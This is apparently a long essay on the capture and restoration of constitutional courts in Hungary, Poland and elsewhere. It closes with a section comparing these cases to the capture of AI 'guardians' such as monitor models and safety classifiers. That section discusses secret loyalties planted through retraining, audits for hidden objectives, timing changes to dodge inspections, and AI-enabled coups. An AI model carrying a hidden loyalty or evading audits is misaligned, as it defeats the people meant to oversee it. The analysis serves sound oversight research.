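Dividing appointments among several bodies makes it harder for one party to fill every seat. O'Donohue thinks concentrated power over selection makes capture possible and recommends dispersing it. Colombia's Senate elects the nine constitutional judges, but the president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State (the highest administrative court) each nominate the candidates for three of the seats. Both dissenters in the 2010 case were President Uribe's nominees. In Guatemala, however, the coalition that protected corrupt politicians tried to influence all five of the bodies that choose the main constitutional judges. Each body, including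 the national university and the bar association, chooses one judge.

South Korea shows both the benefit and the drawback of dividing judicial appointments among institutions. The president, parliament and the chief justice each choose three of the nine constitutional judges. In October 2024 parliament's three seats fell vacant while the parties argued over how to share them. That left six judges, one fewer than the law required for a hearing, and the court had to suspend the requirement to keep working. In December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and parliament impeached him. The acting president then refused to appoint the three judges parliament had finally elected. The next acting president appointed two of them, and in April 2025 the court removed Yoon by eight votes to none. One of the eight was a judge Yoon had chosen, which made the ruling hard to dismiss as partisan.

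A default rule can reduce the risk that one official blocks an appointment. Tika (2026), in *Strengthening democratic guardrails*, cites the Venice Commission's advice that if a Polish president obstructs an appointment by refusing to swear in a judge, the judge should be able to take the oath without him.

A two-thirds rule gives the opposition a say only if no party can reach two-thirds alone, as Tika points out and Hungary showed. Where parties do need each other's votes, they can refuse to agree. Spain's parliament needs three-fifths of its members to renew the council that appoints senior judges, and the two main parties failed to agree on a new council from December 2018 until June 2024. A 2021 law barred the expired council from making appointments, so seats on the Supreme Court stayed empty.

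A rule for breaking deadlock helps, but its design matters. If a simple majority can fill a vacant seat after six months, the government only has to wait six months. If the old members stay on, whichever side chose them has no reason to negotiate. Israel's 2025 law is more balanced. When two Supreme Court seats have been vacant for a year, the coalition and the opposition each name three candidates, and each must accept one from the other's list. This fills both seats and gives each side one, though it probably also encourages both sides to propose partisans.

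In Germany, each chamber of parliament elects half of the sixteen constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, and if one chamber takes too long, the other can now fill the seat. A December 2024 amendment added this fallback to the constitution, along with the number of judges and their twelve-year terms. Zillessen (2026), in *Antizipation ist die beste Verteidigung* ("anticipation is the best defense"), argues that an authoritarian government could put German courts under pressure much as Donald Trump has done in the United States, so it makes sense to look for weak points early. One remaining weak point is that the two-thirds requirement itself is still in an ordinary statute. The requirement can also delay appointments. In July 2025, a dispute over one nominee delayed the election of three judges until September.

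Fixing a court's size in the constitution blocks the most common kind of packing, which is adding seats by ordinary law, as Argentina and Venezuela did. Poland's constitution sets the number of constitutional judges at fifteen, so Law and Justice had to fight over particular seats, which made the illegality much easier to see. The party still captured the tribunal, and a government that can amend the constitution can change the number, as Fidesz did in Hungary when it added four judges. A fixed size also prevents a later government from adding honest judges to a court that its predecessor packed, and it keeps the court from growing with its workload.

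Foreign courts and foreign money are the only safeguards here that a national majority can't repeal, though its government can leave the organization behind them or defy it. A 2018 order from the EU's court returned Polish judges to work within months, and Hungary strengthened its judges' council in 2023 because it wanted EU money. Boese and her colleagues' finding about democratic neighbors is also consistent with outside influence slowing capture. FES, a German political foundation, wants democratic governments to set conditions for cooperation earlier, requiring that a country keep a pluralist parliament and not use procedure to manufacture supermajorities.

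Withholding money puts little pressure on a government that doesn't need it, and it hurts people who never supported that government. It also lets a ruling party present itself as the nation's defender against foreigners. The body holding the money has other interests too. In December 2023 the European Commission released about 10 billion euros to Hungary, citing its judicial reforms, one day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection.

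## Undoing capture: Hungary and Poland in 2026

A government that inherits a captured court faces a dilemma. If it respects the judges' tenure, the court stays captured until their terms end. If it removes them, it repeats the method that produced the capture and gives the next government a precedent. Hungary and Poland were both in this position in 2026. Hungary's new government had enough votes to amend the constitution and used them to remove several officeholders. Poland's government lacked those votes, and by November two rival groups each claimed to run the Constitutional Tribunal.

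Appealing to judicial independence doesn't settle whether officeholders may be removed. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that protecting officeholders from removal makes sense only where their institution does its job, and that a government may have to step in if the institution persistently fails to. But someone has to decide whether the institution has failed, and the government that will fill the empty seats has an interest in finding that it has.

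### Hungary's Seventeenth Amendment

On April 12, 2026, Hungarian voters ended sixteen years of Fidesz government. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won about 54 percent of the vote and 70 percent of the seats, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Fidesz and its ally also had a two-thirds majority after 2010. Sadurski had expected the two-thirds requirement to protect Fidesz's changes, but Tisza met it in the same election that removed Fidesz from power.

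Magyar had promised during the campaign to remove the officeholders who had failed to check Orbán's government, unless they resigned first. In July parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment, which immediately ended the term of the country's president, Tamás Sulyok. It also restored the age limit of seventy for constitutional judges, which Fidesz had abolished. This ended the terms of four of the fifteen judges on September 1, including the court's president, Péter Polt, whose term would otherwise have run until 2037.

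The court regained the power to review tax and budget laws, which it had lost in the 2010 dispute over severance pay, and its judges can again elect their own president. Both changes make it easier for the court to stop Tisza. But Orbán also widened the court's jurisdiction in some ways while he packed it, so these changes alone are weak evidence that Tisza isn't capturing the court. The seat count is better evidence, because even if Tisza gives all four vacancies to its own supporters, they will be well short of the eight votes needed for a majority.

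Removing Sulyok was the most drastic step. The constitution already provided for impeachment, but the Constitutional Court, which Fidesz had shaped, would have decided the case with no deadline. The Helsinki Committee therefore accepted a one-time provision aimed at a single person, as long as no milder means was available and the government explained exactly what Sulyok had done wrong. The draft's only explanation was a "serious loss of public trust."

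### Five days to comment

The government published its draft on June 22 and gave the public five days to respond. The Helsinki Committee reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight days. Five days was still an improvement on the process for the Sixteenth Amendment, which passed in June with no public consultation. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law*, warned that the plans to remove Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards and could halt progress toward restoring the rule of law.

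The government described the amendment as a transitional measure to keep institutions working properly until Hungary has a new constitution. It cited an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters" and also wanted access to EU money that Orbán's government had lost. This appeal to voters is stronger than the one Fidesz made after 2010, because Magyar had announced the removals before the election.

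The claim that the measures are transitional is weaker because removing an officeholder is final, as three Helsinki Committee lawyers point out in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026). They think such an unusual step could have justified asking the Venice Commission for an opinion, and certainly called for a longer debate.

Critics object most strongly to a provision that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from running again. Nobody had proposed it before the election, and it does nothing to repair a captured institution. Because Tisza is a new party, the provision will exclude far more opposition politicians than Tisza members at the next election. A measure that doesn't fit its stated purpose and mainly hurts the government's rivals looks like an ordinary attempt to gain partisan advantage.

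The amendment also reduced the number of subjects on which legislation requires a two-thirds vote in parliament. The lawyers consider this controversial and in no way urgent, but it will mostly help later governments with smaller majorities, since Tisza already has two-thirds. Fidesz, by contrast, made it harder for later governments to legislate when it raised the thresholds.

### Which judges should have left

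The age limit applies to everyone, and the Helsinki Committee welcomes it as a rule for the future. But it is an arbitrary way to restore the court, because a judge's age has nothing to do with how that judge got the seat. Fazekas and her colleagues would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz's majority elected without meaningful participation by the opposition. This criterion follows from the reason for removing judges at all, and the government would not have to evaluate each judge's opinions to apply it. The Helsinki Committee would also have let the removed judges stand again under new rules.

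But the lawyers' proposal would have emptied more seats, and under the existing rules Tisza alone would have filled them. Applying the removals consistently could therefore have given Tisza the majority it did not gain by removing only four judges. To prevent this, the lawyers would pair the removals with new rules for electing judges that give the current opposition a real say, along with safeguards to stop it from blocking appointments indefinitely. Parliament adopted no such rules with the amendment, so removing only four judges, though a mistake, was probably safer than removing more.

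Two other important posts are the presidencies of the Kúria (the supreme court) and the National Judicial Office. Judges can now recommend up to three candidates for each, and the country's president must nominate one of them. Magyar outlined a procedure for removing the current holders. Judges would start a recall, and parliament could complete it if two-thirds of the judges voting agreed.

Although that seems to respect judicial independence, it could leave the Kúria's president, András Zs. Varga, in charge of judges who had just tried to remove him, because he would stay in office even if 60 percent of them voted against him. The Helsinki Committee also expects many judges to hold back for fear of retaliation if a recall fails, which is the same coordination problem as in Weingast's game. The committee would rather have parliament end both presidents' terms once judges have taken part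 in choosing their successors. It thinks Varga has little claim to protection because of the way parliament appointed him.

### Poland: eight new judges and five missing oaths

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 and refused to cooperate with the captured tribunal. By November 2026 it had declined to publish 85 rulings, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). Law and Justice had also refused to publish rulings by the old tribunal in 2016.

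Justice minister Adam Bodnar tried to repair the tribunal by statute. His proposals would have made appointments less political and required politicians to wait out a "quarantine" before becoming constitutional judges. Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) explains that this route was blocked when Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the presidency in 2025.

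Expiring terms helped the coalition more than legislation could. Many of the judges whom Law and Justice had elected from late 2015 onward were reaching the end of their nine years. The coalition left the first vacancies empty, then elected eight judges between March and September 2026. Those eight hold a majority of the fifteen seats, and no judge had to leave early.

Nawrocki refused to receive the oaths of five of the eight, citing the method of their appointment or their qualifications. One of the five was Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk. Law and Justice had moved two of its own politicians straight from the Sejm to the tribunal in 2019, but Tusk's government was badly placed to do much the same because it had wanted a waiting period before politicians could join the tribunal. The five took their oaths before a notary and sent them to the president's office. The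 tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to Law and Justice, would not let them start work.

The government treats the president's part in the oath as ceremonial, and Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, largely agrees. The tribunal ruled in 2015 that presidents must receive the oath. According to Szczerbiak, Nawrocki and the Law and Justice party argue that the constitution requires an oath "before the President" and that the five gave up their seats by holding improper ceremonies. They are wrong about the constitution, because the oath appears only in a statute. But a statute is still law, and even the old tribunal gave no cases to judges who hadn't taken the oath. Nawrocki probably had no right to refuse to receive the oath, but that doesn't prove that judges can take up their seats without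 him.

The two sides also disagree about whether the tribunal's actions since 2016 are valid. Citing the judgments of the two European courts, the government argues that the understudy judges and the faulty appointments of Święczkowski and his predecessor compromised the whole institution. Its opponents reply that Law and Justice's 2015 appointments were lawful and that the tribunal had no jurisdiction to rule otherwise, a position that the European judgments make hard to maintain. The opponents also object that a government may not choose which rulings to recognize. This argument is stronger, because the next government could refuse to recognize the new judges' rulings.

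### October 30 and the quorum

On October 30, 2026, state security officers escorted the new judges into the tribunal. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five whose oaths Nawrocki had refused, announced that the leadership was incapable of acting properly. She invoked a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head in such a case, and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. Riot police held back protesters and kept both men out. Nawrocki abandoned a trip to Senegal, entered the building in the early hours and got into a physical confrontation with Korwin-Piotrowska. He called the events a forcible takeover. Tusk said the judges had only taken up their duties after weeks of obstruction.

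Korwin-Piotrowska later explained the timing in an interview summarized in Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK* (2026). She said the judges expected to cause the least social harm while Święczkowski was out of Warsaw and Nawrocki was on his way abroad. That may be true, but people planning an unlawful seizure would also have chosen that afternoon.

The eight new judges met as the tribunal's general assembly on November 3. According to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026), the other seven stayed away. A 2016 statute requires two-thirds of the "general number" of judges to attend, which would normally mean ten. One of the eight, Sławomir Patyra, argued that the general number should exclude the two suspended men and Jarosław Wyrembak, the last judge in one of the three disputed seats. The eight then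 voted unanimously that they had a quorum.

| Judges counted | Two-thirds, rounded up | Present |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 10 | 8 |
| Thirteen, without the two suspended judges | 9 | 8 |
| Twelve, also without Wyrembak | 8 | 8 |
| Eleven, also without Maciej Taborowski | 8 | 7 |

The meeting therefore needed all three exclusions, and two of them depended on suspensions that Korwin-Piotrowska herself had ordered four days earlier. The last row shows a problem that emerged later in the month. Taborowski, one of the eight, was still on the list of practicing advocates when the assembly met. The bar removed him on November 25, with effect from November 2. Rzeczpospolita's *Jedno spóźnione pismo może uratować Święczkowskiego?* (2026) reports doubts about whether he was entitled to take part. Without him, the assembly would have fallen short even by Patyra's method.

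Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) compares the meeting to the vote by six judges that led to Julia Przyłębska's appointment as president of the Constitutional Tribunal in 2016. Tusk's government relies on the EU court's judgment against that appointment. The government's judges have a better claim to their seats than the understudies had, but they took control by a similarly doubtful vote.

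### Courts that don't recognize each other

Święczkowski and Sochański turned to the Supreme Court chamber that had replaced the Disciplinary Chamber in 2022. On November 6 one of its judges found that he had no jurisdiction. Four days later a panel of the same chamber annulled both suspensions. In Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski wróci na stanowisko prezesa TK?* (2026), one Supreme Court judge says the court had no right to annul the suspensions, while another says the tribunal should comply but worries about how the police would react.

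Korwin-Piotrowska replied that only the tribunal's own disciplinary court could review the suspensions. Rzeczpospolita's *Trwa posiedzenie TK ws. przerwy w czynnościach prezesa Święczkowskiego. Nie stawił się* (2026) reports that the assembly then lifted both men's immunity from prosecution at the prosecutor general's request. This also cut their pay and suspended them again. According to the same article, Święczkowski insisted that no assembly had taken place and that he was not suspended, and on November 26 the disciplinary court suspended him for twelve months.

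Meanwhile, on November 18, three chambers of the Supreme Court, sitting together, had resolved that a tribunal ruling is valid only if every judge on the panel took the oath in the president's presence, and that rulings bind everyone even if the government doesn't publish them. Nasz Dziennik's *Trzy izby SN o orzeczeniu TK* (2026) reports that more than forty judges took part, and that the great majority had joined the court through the National Council of the Judiciary after 2017, when Law and Justice changed how the council's members were chosen. In Rzeczpospolita's *Żurek* (2026), justice minister Waldemar Żurek dismissed the result as a "pseudo-resolution" by people who were not properly judges.

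The part about publication is sound regardless of who adopted it, and Law and Justice's opponents argued for the same principle in 2016. The part about oaths gives the president the veto that the tribunal rejected in 2015, and it threatens future decisions. Szadkowska (2026), in *Spór o TK. Sąd Najwyższy dolał benzyny do ognia*, complains that the Supreme Court answered a question nobody had asked and in effect destroyed the retaken tribunal's future rulings.

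Poland now has no court that both sides accept as entitled to settle this. The government doubts the Supreme Court because of how its judges were appointed, and the Supreme Court's majority doubts the tribunal for a similar reason.

Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) describes a rule for assigning cases that the eight judges adopted when they met again on December 4. Panels are to follow alphabetical order, allowing for the type and number of cases, and any exception needs specific written reasons. The rule limits the tribunal's head, who could otherwise steer sensitive cases to friendly judges. The two sides also disagree about the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171 waiting cases in early November, but Święczkowski says only about 300 are really undecided, with the rest still in preliminary review.

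Panels chosen alphabetically will often include a judge whom one side rejects. Ten of the fifteen judges have taken an oath before a president, as the Supreme Court requires, and twelve qualify under Patyra's argument. Only seven qualify under both, four older judges and three new ones. Five of those seven could form a panel and decide some cases, and neither side could cite a rejected judge as a reason to ignore the result. But the four older judges stayed away on November 3, and nobody has adopted a rule for forming such panels.

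### Conditions for removing officeholders

The Venice Commission addressed the general question in March 2026, in an opinion on a Polish bill about judges appointed or promoted since 2018. As the Helsinki Committee summarizes it, the commission regards protection from removal as a means of preserving the rule of law. A government may therefore set it aside to restore the rule of law, but only under four conditions:

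- The reasons are clear and public.
- Broad professional and public consultation comes first.
- The people removed do not suffer disproportionate harm.
- An independent procedure chooses their successors.

In 2024 the commission had added that someone whose appointment was unconstitutional can't claim the constitution's protection. This covers Poland's understudy judges, who took seats that were already filled. It doesn't cover most of Hungary's constitutional judges, because Fidesz changed the rules before electing them. The principle therefore favors a party that can amend the constitution to capture a court over one that has to violate it.

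The Helsinki Committee tries to close this gap by treating one-sided election as a defect too. Taken literally, that rule is too broad. Poland's Sejm has always elected constitutional judges by an ordinary majority, so a later government could dismiss Tusk's eight judges as single-party nominees. The committee's underlying complaint, that Fidesz ended the opposition's role in choosing judges without the opposition's consent, is narrower and harder to misuse. Under a rule based on that complaint, only judges elected after such a change would lose their protection.

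A captor can easily satisfy the first two of the four conditions, since anyone can hold hearings and write a long justification, as Law and Justice did in its White Paper. The Helsinki Committee replies that a precise account of what each officeholder did would make it harder for a later majority to use the removals as a precedent. It probably would, but only if that majority cares whether it is comparing its own removals to the earlier ones honestly.

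Consultation also takes time, and captured officeholders can use that time to obstruct. That is a reasonable excuse for limiting consultation in Poland, where the government's laws keep getting vetoed, but a poor one in Hungary, where the Helsinki Committee asked to extend the deadline by six days, from June 27 to July 3.

Outside confirmation is harder to fake. Tusk's government can point to two European courts that found the tribunal improperly constituted, and a government capturing a healthy court is unlikely to get such a judgment. But a finding that a court is defective doesn't settle who may repair it or how, and neither European court authorized a contested judge to suspend the tribunal's president.

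The fourth condition best distinguishes restoration from capture, because a government that wants an obedient court has little reason to remove judges if its opponents must agree to the replacements. Neither country has met this condition so far. Tisza can elect constitutional judges without opposition votes, and Tusk's coalition chose all eight of its judges under the old rules after its reform failed.

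The drawback of sharing the choice is that it gives a say to the party that carried out the capture. Fidesz could refuse every candidate and produce a deadlock like Spain's. A deadlock-breaking rule like Israel's would limit the damage, but it would also bring some partisans back onto the court.

Even a good rule is hard to apply after a capture, because the institution that would normally apply it is the one in dispute. However the rule is worded, a government can still describe its own takeover as a restoration. But if the rule requires the new majority to share appointments, outsiders can at least check that claim without judging anyone's motives.

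Hungary has a chance to adopt one. The government planned to start work on a new constitution in September 2026, spend at least a year on it and then hold a referendum. It said this must not be another "unilateral process that excludes the other side". Tisza has enough votes by itself to write the new rules for electing constitutional judges, including one that would prevent any later two-thirds majority from choosing them alone. Poland's government has no similar chance while Nawrocki can veto its bills, and the country elects a new parliament in 2027.

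## Whether the controller of AI guardians could capture them

Hungary's and Poland's governments put new judges on their courts because they could not count on the old ones to change their minds. The controller of an AI guardian, meaning the person, company or government that can train, instruct, replace or shut down the guardian, may be able to change its verdicts directly. Having several guardians makes capture harder only if they don't share a controller, and some existing proposals address this condition better than others.

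### Proposals for separated powers among AI systems

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents have different owners and do business with one another online. No single owner can inspect the whole network, so the design divides the network's government into three branches. The agents make the rules by writing smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that run automatically and that anyone can read. Ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans judge what goes wrong. Every agent has a human owner who can lose money for its misconduct.

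At least five agents must sponsor a proposed rule, and 60 percent must take part in the vote. Software then checks the winning proposal against a constitution that only humans can amend. While the agents work, a component called the Guardian compares their behavior with their usual pattern and freezes anything abnormal. A human Override Panel can lift the freeze, penalize the owner or amend the constitution.

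Anyone trying to capture this system would probably start with the panel, which has at least five members and preferably seven, none of them connected to a participating agent. Each member pays a deposit, and the deposits together equal the value of the project the panel supervises. An attacker who bribed five of seven members would have to cover the deposits they risked losing, about 71 percent of that value. But this assumes the attacker has to bribe members one at a time. The deposits don't protect against a party that chooses the members, which is how Fidesz took control of Hungary's Constitutional Court.

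Ruan and Zhang acknowledge other gaps in their design. Four "clerk" agents register participants, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. The clerks can't vote, and public contracts limit what they may do, but this version of the design otherwise depends on them being trustworthy. It also can't guarantee that the companies supplying the underlying language models are honest, and it needs at least one of the three branches to stay honest.

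The paper describes an experiment with 200 agents, 15 percent of them adversarial, and another with 50 to 1,000. It lists the main language model as still to be selected, so the main runs had presumably not taken place. The human judges are simulated, so even a good result would show little about whether someone could capture a real panel.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) has a much broader scope, treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. It maps how each of the four exercises economic, physical and official power and influences what people know and the stories they believe. It then proposes checks and balances among all four. It claims only that these AI systems now make decisions and coordinate people on a scale that used to require an institution, not that they are persons.

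The paper describes its arguments as "largely conceptual" and assumes a liberal democracy that can already distribute power, so it doesn't cover a government that is dismantling one. Its fourth actor, AI systems, also lacks the independence Madison wanted for each branch, because businesses train these systems and governments can order businesses to withdraw them. Businesses and governments are two of the other three actors, and AI systems that they can retrain or switch off aren't much of a check on either.

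*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a simpler suggestion. If several companies have similarly capable AI systems, those systems could monitor one another wherever the stakes are high. This is closest to what "plural guardians" means here, but it is not yet a design.

Individual AI guardians are already in everyday use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the main model from answering dangerous requests. But Anthropic trains both the classifiers and the main model.

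### How the methods of capture compare

Most ways of capturing a court have an AI counterpart, though none matches exactly.

| Capturing a court | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing loyal judges | Buying guardians from a compliant supplier | One purchase can fill every seat with copies of the same model |
| Forcing judges to retire | Withdrawing a model | The controller can bring the same model back unchanged |
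| Disciplining judges | Retraining a guardian | Discipline makes judges afraid to object, while retraining can remove the objection |
| Cutting a court's jurisdiction | Removing permission to see files or block actions | A close match, but changing a setting needs no vote in parliament |
| Cutting pay or budgets | Cutting computing power | Unpaid judges can still rule, but a guardian without computing power stops |
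| Raising the quorum or voting threshold | Changing how many guardians must answer or agree | Software can count a missing guardian as a yes or as a no |
| Refusing to publish rulings | Deleting logs or blocking alerts | Judges can talk to the press, but a guardian has only the channels its controller allows |

The most worrying difference between courts and AI guardians is retraining. A government with three friendly judges out of nine has to replace at least two others to get a majority. If nine guardians are copies of one model, retraining that model can change all nine verdicts at once. If they come from nine separate suppliers and three already favor the controller, it still has to influence at least two more suppliers.

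Some differences help the defenders. Outsiders can give a guardian the same thousand cases before and after an update and see which verdicts changed, which nobody can do with a judge. Defenders can also choose what happens when a guardian is missing. Suppose three guardians must all approve an action and someone withdraws one of them. The withdrawal removes a veto if the system counts silence as approval, but stops the action if it counts silence as an objection. Poland's government could gain from paralyzing the Constitutional Tribunal because the government's laws stayed in force while the court couldn't sit. Counting silence as an objection would remove that incentive, but it would also let anyone who can disable a guardian halt the whole system.

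### Loyal guardians and people who can refuse

The argument that a controller could capture plural guardians has four premises:

1. Whoever trains, instructs or replaces a guardian can change its verdicts.
2. One party can gain these powers over several guardians.
3. It can do so by steps that look routine.
4. Nobody left can respond in time.

The premise about changing verdicts is the easiest to support. Companies routinely retrain their models, and Davidson and colleagues point out that any retraining could produce a model that acts against its original rules. They describe three dangers, each affecting guardians differently.

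One danger is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly puts one leader's instructions first. Such a guardian would approve whatever the leader wanted, but outsiders could discover the problem by reading its rules. A second danger is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. If an AI company's research is done by AI systems that obey only its head, he or she might order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then pass it on to later ones. The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. Auditors with weaker tools might then be unable to find a secret loyalty.

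In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues thought it would still be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They expected this to get easier as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would be watching. They cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Auditors may therefore benefit more from access to a guardian's training data than from more chances to question it.

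Retraining is also risky for a would-be captor because it is imprecise. A guardian trained to overlook one official's abuses might start overlooking other people's too, and somebody might notice.

A larger worry is that AI could replace people who can refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his colleagues argue that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, whose reluctance to carry out such orders has been an important limit on power. In October 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, but the public outcry badly damaged Nixon. Davidson and his colleagues are especially concerned about loyal AI replacing staff in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

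Appointees sometimes surprise the people who choose them. Fidesz put István Stumpf on Hungary's Constitutional Court, where he often sided against the party. Fidesz had to accept his votes until his term ended, whereas the controller of an AI guardian could retrain it.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's leadership crisis shows how much a board's power depends on whether people will follow it. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the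 letter.

By the night of November 21, the company had agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new members.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. In O'Donnell's terms, they were authorized and willing to act, but not able to make their decision last. The episode also complicates the point about refusal, because the employees' refusal defeated the board that was meant to check the chief executive. If AI systems had been doing the employees' work, the threat to leave would have been empty. The outcome would then have depended on whether those systems took instructions from the board or from Altman.

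It is less clear that the episode was a capture. Altman did not choose the new directors alone. Lawyers hired by the new board later found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The employees may have been right that the directors had handled the matter badly. The case is evidence of how weak formal control of an AI company can be, but it involved no AI guardian, so it doesn't show how easily anyone could change a guardian's verdicts.

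### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The US government's order to Anthropic is more direct evidence about control of the models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, while keeping its other models available.

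Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably relied on a power to impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation a new rule would need.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, explained the order by saying that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations reports two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, or that the order was part of an older dispute over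 limits on the Pentagon's use of its models.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. While the controls were in place, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

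So an outside party got a guardian's owner to retrain it in under three weeks. This only partly supports the first premise, because the change made the safeguards stricter, on a subject where governments have a legitimate interest, and Anthropic did the training itself. Also, neither model had any authority over the government. The withdrawal was closer to emptying a court than to packing one, because it removed the models without producing any that would decide in the government's favor.

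Within weeks, the order also affected a second supplier, OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a wide release after more testing and meetings. Two leading American companies had thus changed who could use their newest models because of the same government. As with checking institutions, the chance of losing every guardian depends mostly on whether one party can influence them all, and suppliers in one country share a government. But controlling when a company may release a model gives a government much less power than controlling what the model says.

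### Did the steps look routine?

The letter to Anthropic did not look routine, and customers around the world noticed immediately, but the events around it were much less conspicuous. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 8 an article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt at licensing without a basis in statute. The Commerce Department acted on June 12 using export law, and no court stopped it during the 18 days that the controls lasted.

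The legal basis for the order was doubtful, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied its order to foreigners from every country. The department had also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting to them. One company sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

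Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Scheppele made the same kind of argument about the Frankenstate. In a hypothetical example, the article warns that the government could secretly treat one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to new models and deny the other party that access. The article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

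The government reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. As Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so these are not two independent voices.)

Changes to a guardian could attract even less attention, because companies adjust classifiers, permissions and instructions as part of ordinary maintenance, usually for good technical reasons. Davidson and colleagues imagine a case in which engineers want an AI system to follow ethical limits as well as the law, but managers successfully object that the limits would harm productivity. The managers need not be planning to seize power, but the system they approve would later help someone who is, as long as the orders were technically legal.

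### Whether anyone could respond in time

Capturing a court usually takes months or years, which gives the opposition, foreign governments and the judges themselves time to react. A controller may need only hours to replace a guardian. Suppose outside auditors inspect a guardian every 90 days, and the controller needs an altered version in place for five days to get an irreversible action approved. If the controller picks those five days at random, there is about a 6 percent chance that an inspection falls within them, but a controller who knows the schedule can pick days when no inspection is due.

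In both real cases, people responded. OpenAI's employees reversed a dismissal within five days. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter four days after Anthropic received it, and the controls ended after two and a half weeks of negotiation. But these were public events. Users find out at once when a model is withdrawn, because it stops answering. They could miss the retraining of a guardian, because it would keep answering and most of its verdicts may not change.

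This makes the last premise the least certain of the four. It is false wherever outsiders can see that a guardian has changed and still have the staff and authority to intervene. It becomes more plausible as AI systems replace the people who would have noticed the change, or if the controller's AI is much more capable than the auditors'. A controller who could act before anyone responded wouldn't need the steps to look routine either.

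### Independent suppliers, frozen versions and shared rules

The most common response to the risk of capture is to buy guardians from several independent suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for military AI, but note in a footnote that separate developers can still fail together if they all rely on one company's AI to build their systems. They also warn against merging the leading AI projects, because no comparable outside system would be left to monitor the merged project.

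Independent suppliers may still depend on the same customer. If the government buys the guardians that check it, it can drop a strict supplier and pay a more lenient one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company tried to negotiate limits on how its models could be used. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. This doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted weaker limits, but any supplier could see what it might lose by refusing. A court or legislature should therefore choose at least some of the guardians that check the executive, and pay for them out of its own budget.

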